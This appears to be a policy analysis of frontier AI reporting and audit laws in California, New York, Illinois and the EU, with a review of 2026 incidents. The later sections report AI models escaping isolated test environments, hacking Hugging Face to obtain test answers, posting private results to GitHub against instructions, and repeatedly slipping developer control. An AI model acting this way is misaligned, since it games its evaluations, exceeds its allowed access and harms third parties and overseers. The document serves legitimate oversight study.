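Controlled trials can't provide the missing evidence about catastrophic AI risks, because nobody can release a dangerous model to half the world and compare death rates. Regulators also have much more power over drugs than over AI, because a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Some of the evidence about drugs therefore depends on this approval requirement, a substantive rule that many supporters of AI disclosure haven't asked for.

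### What made evidence usable

| Rule | What gives the numbers context | Main consequence of not reporting |
|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, existing products, before 2016 | Official list of chemicals on the market | Usually none, because the EPA rarely ordered tests |
| REACH | Register by substance and quantity | No legal right to sell |
| US crash-reporting order | None, as the order doesn't require mileage | Fines |
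| US trial-results law | Register of trials as they begin | Fines that the FDA had not imposed by 2020 |

A denominator, the total against which to compare a count, mattered most for identifying a trend from the reports. It is often easy to collect, since a company that can count its crashes usually knows how far its cars have driven. Anthropic gave a denominator for its blocked agent actions, but OpenAI gave none for its reports of worrying behaviour.

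Definitions have to be stable as well as clear. NHTSA said it kept the 30-second limit partly because changing it would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. But in 2025 it dropped many minor crashes from the reporting requirement, so counts from before and after that change can't be compared directly. A wider definition costs more and brings in trivial cases, while a narrower one misses events such as the blocked ambulances, so officials need other sources of information either way.

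Automatic consequences matter more than large fines. Under REACH, a company that doesn't register a chemical can't legally sell it. Medical journals achieved something similar without a law, because researchers wanted to publish. In 2005, leading journals began to refuse papers on trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73 percent between May and October. The threat of a $10,000-a-day fine did less because nobody expected the FDA to impose it.

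Automatic consequences ensure that companies file reports, but the regulator still needs skilled staff to judge their quality. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals since 2016 and had struggled to recruit the staff it needed. The EPA's power to charge companies fees that help pay for the reviews expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). An AI regulator would have far fewer reports to read, but it would compete for expert staff with the developers it was checking, which can pay much more.

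## How reporting and audit laws collect evidence

Four laws require, or will soon require, frontier developers to report on their own work. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach those duties since August 2026. None of these laws requires developers to run the same tests every year, so anyone looking for a trend will have to piece it together from documents written for other purposes.

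The three state laws share most of their wording. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later stages of training as well as the first. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must publish a few facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

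Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

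Wiener dropped several provisions of SB 1047 from SB 53, including annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and duties that began before training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has adopted both the deadline and the audits.

In Europe, much of the detail is in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Most of the leading American developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

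| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Compute threshold** | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| **Deadline for serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
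| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | No separate duty |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Yearly | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| **First state report on incidents** | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None scheduled |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

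The fines differ enormously. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the European maximum is €600 million.

### Published safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous abilities, the protections it applies, how it secures unreleased models, and how it handles risks from its own use of them. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

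A framework contains promises rather than measurements, but it can show which measurements the developer considers important. The 30-day rule also creates a public record of how those promises change. If a company raised its threshold for dangerous biology skills shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, readers could compare the two versions of the framework and ask why the threshold changed.

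The companies write the promises themselves, though, and SB 53 only requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little more demanding, because it requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each one.

Both laws let the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies good reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. A developer that promises to test its safeguards every month breaks the law if it misses a month, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" faces little risk of a fine.

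The European code comes closer to what Newsom wanted. Developers that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, and must explain the assumptions behind the estimate. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but officials who receive it every year can check how accurate earlier forecasts were. Developers send the full framework to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

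### Reports when a model is released

A frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, the document many developers already publish with a new model.

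These reports could supply some of the missing evidence about safety tests, since a large developer has to summarise its results even when unwelcome. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But the law doesn't say which tests to run, so a developer can switch tests between models and leave readers unable to compare the results.

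The reports also come late. A legislator may learn about a new ability on the day customers get it, by which time the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use.

A small provision in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which could help people track changes over time. Researchers could collect results from every developer automatically, although comparing them would still depend on developers using similar tests.

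Developers in all three states may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. None of the laws requires officials to routinely compare the two versions, so developers largely decide for themselves whether their redactions are justified.

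European officials get earlier and more regular information. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training. The Commission must also publish a list of the models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the code, developers send the AI Office a detailed report on each such model around the time of its release. With some exceptions, they must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. These updates could show whether a model's safeguards still work, which few public sources track.

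### Summaries of risk from internal use

The state laws go further than the EU's AI Act on internal deployment. A company can use a model for its own research without placing it on the European market, and much of the Act may then not apply. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but developers there need the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

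This is the only state requirement that produces regular reports about models the public can't see. In principle, officials could learn from these reports how quickly developers are handing research over to AI and how closely people supervise the results. A developer could hardly assess the risk of an AI system evading control inside the company without looking at both.

A summary need not contain any figures. A company could write four times a year that it had assessed the risk and found it low, and officials would have regular reports but no figures to compare over time. None of the state laws requires a company to report what share of its research AI does or how it divides its computing power. To track either, an agency would have to persuade developers to include the same few figures in each summary.

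California's legislators may not see the internal-use summaries. SB 53 expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government. It does not expressly allow them to pass on the summaries, and it requires the office to restrict these to staff with a specific need to know. A Californian legislator who wants evidence for the next AI law may therefore have no clear way to get the most relevant documents the state holds. New York's law does allow officials to share the summaries with other parts of government.

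### Incident reports

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

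New York and Illinois use the same definition. Only the item on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone, so it is the only one likely to produce early warnings. It is also the hardest to apply, because a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk rose materially.

If criminals copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though the thieves could now run the model without its safeguards. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and caused $10 million of damage, that would probably not count as a critical safety incident either, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. These near misses are some of the most useful events to count for a legislator who wants to know whether danger is growing.

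The European code covers more of these incidents. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

A California developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but allow only 72 hours for other incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company can't delay the report until it has finished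 investigating. The shorter deadline makes very little difference to measuring a trend, though it matters a great deal in an emergency.

The report can be brief. California's reporting form must cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The form doesn't have to cover how many agents the company was running or how many similar events it had ruled out, so officials will find it hard to calculate a rate from the number of reported events.

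California could also stop receiving incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict as the state's, and the federal rule need not require them to report to the state. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

### Whistleblowers

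Employees can reveal what a company left out of its official reports, such as a failed test or a safeguard that managers switched off to save time. SB 53 protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's reporting rules. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing otherwise.

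Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. A director who has received a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody knew. These requirements work against lawyers' usual advice to keep such warnings out of writing.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, or an accountant who notices that the safety team's budget has vanished, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law. Illinois copied this definition. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own,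 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Whistleblowers are also a poor source of evidence about trends, because the number who come forward depends on their courage and job prospects as well as on the danger they would report. They are more useful for showing that a company's published trend is wrong.

### Third-party audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, noted that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material failures, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the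 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15. An auditor will probably look at how a company identifies incidents, because its framework has to cover that, but the Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to check that the company reported the incidents it found. This omission is strange, because an auditor with access to internal records is one of the few people who could discover an unreported incident.

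The audit is also mainly about compliance. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

California has taken a different approach, with two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Nobody has to hire one to develop or operate an AI system, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The other law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and from then on allows only registered auditors to audit AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

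Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. But developers in California can still assess their own systems, because AB 1405 and SB 813 regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* called SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers do have one new reason to choose an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed standards identified under SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

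In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described a version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission to write both minimum standards for complying with the law and more demanding standards for safety. The final law has no commission and only requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards. Illinois's auditors will start work in 2028 under "generally accepted auditing standards", though the field has few agreed standards. If each auditor uses a different method, their reports will be hard to compare between companies or from year to year.

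### Who pays the auditor, who chooses, and what the auditor sees

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on payment.

These rules address the auditor's fee for the current year, but they don't clearly address whether the developer will hire the auditor again the next year. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American frontier developers, so an auditor that lost a single client could lose between a tenth and a fifth of the American market. Auditors can see this risk without any developer threatening them.

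A large experiment in India suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how accurately they report. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

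The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the source of the money mattered more than the random assignment or the repeat measurements. Auditing AI also takes more judgment than measuring smoke, so a falsely favourable opinion is harder to expose. If anything, that strengthens the case for letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws. A state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

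Auditors can also lose their independence if they hope to work for the company they are auditing. AB 1405 bars an auditor from seeking or accepting work with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the shorter ban, an auditor can sign a favourable report and join the company soon afterwards, which is tempting when developers pay far more than audit firms do.

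Even an honest auditor is limited by what it can access. Illinois law requires a developer to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect real secrets but make it harder to check a complicated calculation or ask a colleague for a second opinion. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the models.

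Anthropic has proposed more generous terms for evaluators, which the Assembly committee's analysis describes. Evaluators would see the developer's full risk report, use its most capable models, and get reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions and whether its redactions were appropriate. Apart from confidential information, they could generally publish what they liked, including concerns about how the developer had treated them. Illinois instead lets the developer redact the auditor's report before anyone else sees it.

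Researchers with good access can learn a lot. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing with deep access and found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

Levi and colleagues advised developers to consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can find and fix problems early. This should make the companies safer, but the first published audits may then show better practices than the companies had in previous years, so a good result wouldn't be evidence of a long record of good behaviour.

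### Government testing before release

Government testing is the most promising source of evidence about where AI is heading, because a government that tests every developer's models can use the same method each time. No company can do this for its rivals' unreleased systems. The UK AI Security Institute's trend data on cybersecurity came from its own tests of developers' models.

The United States first tried compulsory reporting through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked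 the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. As a result, the federal government never began collecting regular reports from every large developer, though those reports would have been confidential.

Testing continued by agreement, and in late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes identified the tasks they had used and compared the models with earlier ones.

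In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this arrangement as licensing in practice. Although the testing is officially voluntary, the arrangement is substantive regulation if the government can block a model after its developer has cooperated fully.

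The public has learned little from the government's AI testing framework. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Without the list of tests and the standard for passing them, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on strong evidence, weak evidence or none. Some results, such as the details of a successful cyberattack, may be too dangerous to publish, but the number of models tested and the general subjects of the tests are much less sensitive.

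The European Commission has firmer legal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ultimately restrict a model or order its withdrawal. But it evaluates a model when it finds the developer's documents insufficient or suspects a serious risk, so it won't necessarily test every new model in the same way.

In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quoted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of this kind in the United States. He wanted qualified outsiders to test large models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government to be able to block models that failed. A testing programme can produce good evidence without the power to block models, but only if developers hand over every model, including the ones they expect to do badly.

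### What governments know and what the public can use

California exempts critical safety incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act. Illinois has similar exemptions, and New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries. Journalists and researchers therefore can't get these documents through public records requests.

Secrecy helps keep people from exploiting weaknesses that developers haven't fixed yet, and officials can still act on a confidential warning. But if a legislator cites secret evidence for a new rule, opponents can't check it, and people can't be reassured by evidence they haven't seen.

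The public gets an annual report. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Because so few companies are involved, officials may have to leave out almost everything that would identify one. If the office reports two incidents one year and four the next, readers won't know whether the danger doubled, one company had a bad year, or another installed a better monitor.

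New York and Illinois give their agencies more discretion over their annual reports, which must also include whatever the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes it recommends to the law. An agency could then publish simple counts from the internal-use summaries, such as how many developers thought the risk had risen since the previous quarter. New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also make its own rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it may be able to ask for the summaries in a consistent form.

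New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Companies must register their name, offices, major owners and contacts, but not their models. The public will therefore know which companies owe reports, but not how many unreleased models they are running unless the companies choose to reveal it.

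## What California's disclosure law did and did not reveal in 2026

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's AI models broke out of a test and attacked another company. The law's first year is therefore useful for judging both arguments. It can show how much evidence a disclosure law produced when something went wrong, and whether legislators had known enough to ask for the right information.

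Soon after Newsom signed the law, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". But the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that the law could discourage start-ups, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz thought it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*).

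Investors kept putting money into California. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cited an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of all venture capital in the country. But half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total is weak evidence of how start-ups fared.

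### What the state received

Anyone can read developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports, because developers publish them on their own websites (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The public knows much less about what developers send to the state.

There is no public count of the incident reports or internal-use summaries that California has received. The state lists the California Office of Emergency Services' annual report on critical safety incidents (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) as first due on 1 January 2027, with nothing filed yet.

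A large developer on the law's default schedule would have sent about three internal-use summaries by early December. If there are five to ten such developers, the office may hold 15 to 30, but developers can choose another schedule and nobody has published the actual number.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (2026) reported that a single AI science adviser at the office reviews the summaries. The adviser can report alarming findings to the Attorney General, but the law gives nobody in the state government the power to make the company change course. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said of the companies' filings, "There's no way to know from the outside." An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but companies fiercely opposed this, and legislators dropped it during negotiations.

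The summaries may contain excellent evidence. But people outside the state government can't use them to judge whether California needs a stronger law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards for the test.

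The models escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which held answers to the test. The Attorney General's office later said the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the activity on its systems and stopped it. Hugging Face was also the first to tell the public, on 16 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests.

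OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better monitoring and more isolated test environments.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

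The parts of the definition on model weights and catastrophic harm fit no better. That leaves deception, the only part that covers near misses. OpenAI's models got around its controls, but finding a flaw in those controls isn't necessarily deceiving the people who built them. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, although a lawyer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking.

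Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wrote that the attack "seemingly" wouldn't qualify under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. He complained that legislators had set the threshold so high that "almost nothing qualifies".

A wider definition would not have required OpenAI to tell the state about this attack before it told the public. The agents' activity began on 9 July, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction. Even if OpenAI had discovered it that day, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 24 July, three days after the company disclosed the attack publicly. The definition matters more for incidents that no victim announces.

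### Other incidents and how people learned of them

On 20 July, the day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that another test had gone wrong. An unreleased model that had been told to keep its test results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards, and then resumed using it inside the company.

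Transformer found that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident. In the meantime, the company celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing a useful model when no law required it to, but it also decided when others would learn about the incident.

Anthropic said on 30 July that its Claude models had also broken into three outside organisations during tests, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions. By 9 September it had disclosed four such incidents. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

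Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This is reassuring about the models, but it also means the incidents probably fell outside the only part of SB 53's definition that covers near misses. A model that openly breaks into a company by mistake can do as much damage as one that hides what it is doing.

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Meta had also found its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, and that outside researchers and OpenAI had discovered more incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

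California learned more by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the inquiry as covering cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face attack.

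On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company had told his office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and their rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of tests.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Who disclosed it |
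|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | An OpenAI model had posted private results on GitHub | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had entered three organisations | Anthropic |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | Attorney General |

There is no sign that SB 53 produced any of these disclosures. Even Bonta's lawsuit relies on older law. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices.

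This partly supports Casado's view that existing law can cope with AI, since an ordinary investigation produced the year's most informative number. But Bonta opened the investigation only after an attack. He also complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quoted him as saying that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was still unknown.

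OpenAI disputes this account. It says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected and cooperated with Bonta's office. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing METR used in its independent investigation of the attack. The payment doesn't prove that METR softened its findings, but it made the inquiry dependent on the company under investigation. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

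### A reporting duty can't reveal what nobody noticed

Developers can report only the incidents they detect. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Even if SB 53 had required developers to report every loss of control, OpenAI could still have failed to detect some incidents.

Monitoring seems to have improved since then. Bonta's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

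Better monitoring will also make a trend harder to identify, as it does in NHTSA's crash reports, because a rise in recorded escapes may only mean that OpenAI is catching more of them. Developers would need to report how many escapes they found, how many agents they ran, and how much of the agents' activity they monitored.

In a statement on 22 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. These changes would help detect such behaviour, but the state would still need a wider definition of a reportable incident to learn what the monitoring found.

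Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described OpenAI's request as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Engadget dated OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. OpenAI's record on SB 53 is less clear. In August 2025, the company wrote to Newsom asking that state rules fit with federal and international ones, but Diario TI pointed out that the letter didn't mention SB 53. OpenAI also reacted positively when Newsom signed the bill. The real change was that OpenAI now asked for the state law to go further.

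### The September order

On 18 September, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought forward the deadlines in the two new laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The state must now publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by May 2027, eight months sooner, and complete its preparations for the registry of auditors by December 2027, 13 months sooner.

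Newsom also gave the Government Operations Agency two months to recommend changes to state law. The agency had to consider placing independent auditors inside the labs, verifying developers' safety documents, requiring an emergency shutdown switch and making developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) gave the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the wider definition of a reportable incident should cover.

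In his 2024 veto, Newsom asked for an analysis of AI's trajectory. In the order, he instead cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He cited no trend data, although data such as METR's had been available for 18 months. The incidents persuaded him to consider measures he had rejected two years earlier.

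Public pressure probably mattered too. CalMatters reported that a researcher had caused alarm that month by resigning from Anthropic and warning that AI could "kill all humans". It also reported that several industry leaders had endorsed a call to slow AI development.

### The November plan

The agency wrote its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom's office released them on 18 November and summarised them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

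Several of the proposals would produce more evidence. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Independent organisations licensed by the state would test models throughout training and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters, the agency also suggested that officials, rather than developers, could assign auditors, and that whistleblower protection should cover contractors and former employees.

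Disclosing how developers use their computing power would come closest to showing where AI is heading. OpenAI has revealed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months, but not the starting share, so readers can't tell whether it rose from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. If every developer reported the actual share several times a year, legislators could see how fast AI was taking over AI research.

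Companies would first need a common definition of automation. An engineer may ask a model for a small correction or leave it to run an experiment overnight, and companies could reasonably disagree about which of these counts. If each used its own definition, their figures would be as hard to compare as those Anthropic and OpenAI now publish voluntarily.

Other proposals are substantive regulation. The state would set minimum safety standards for developers. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input, for example by capping the share of computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI. Such a cap could go out of date as quickly as compute thresholds have.

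The proposed shutdown power has more safeguards. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed.

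The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

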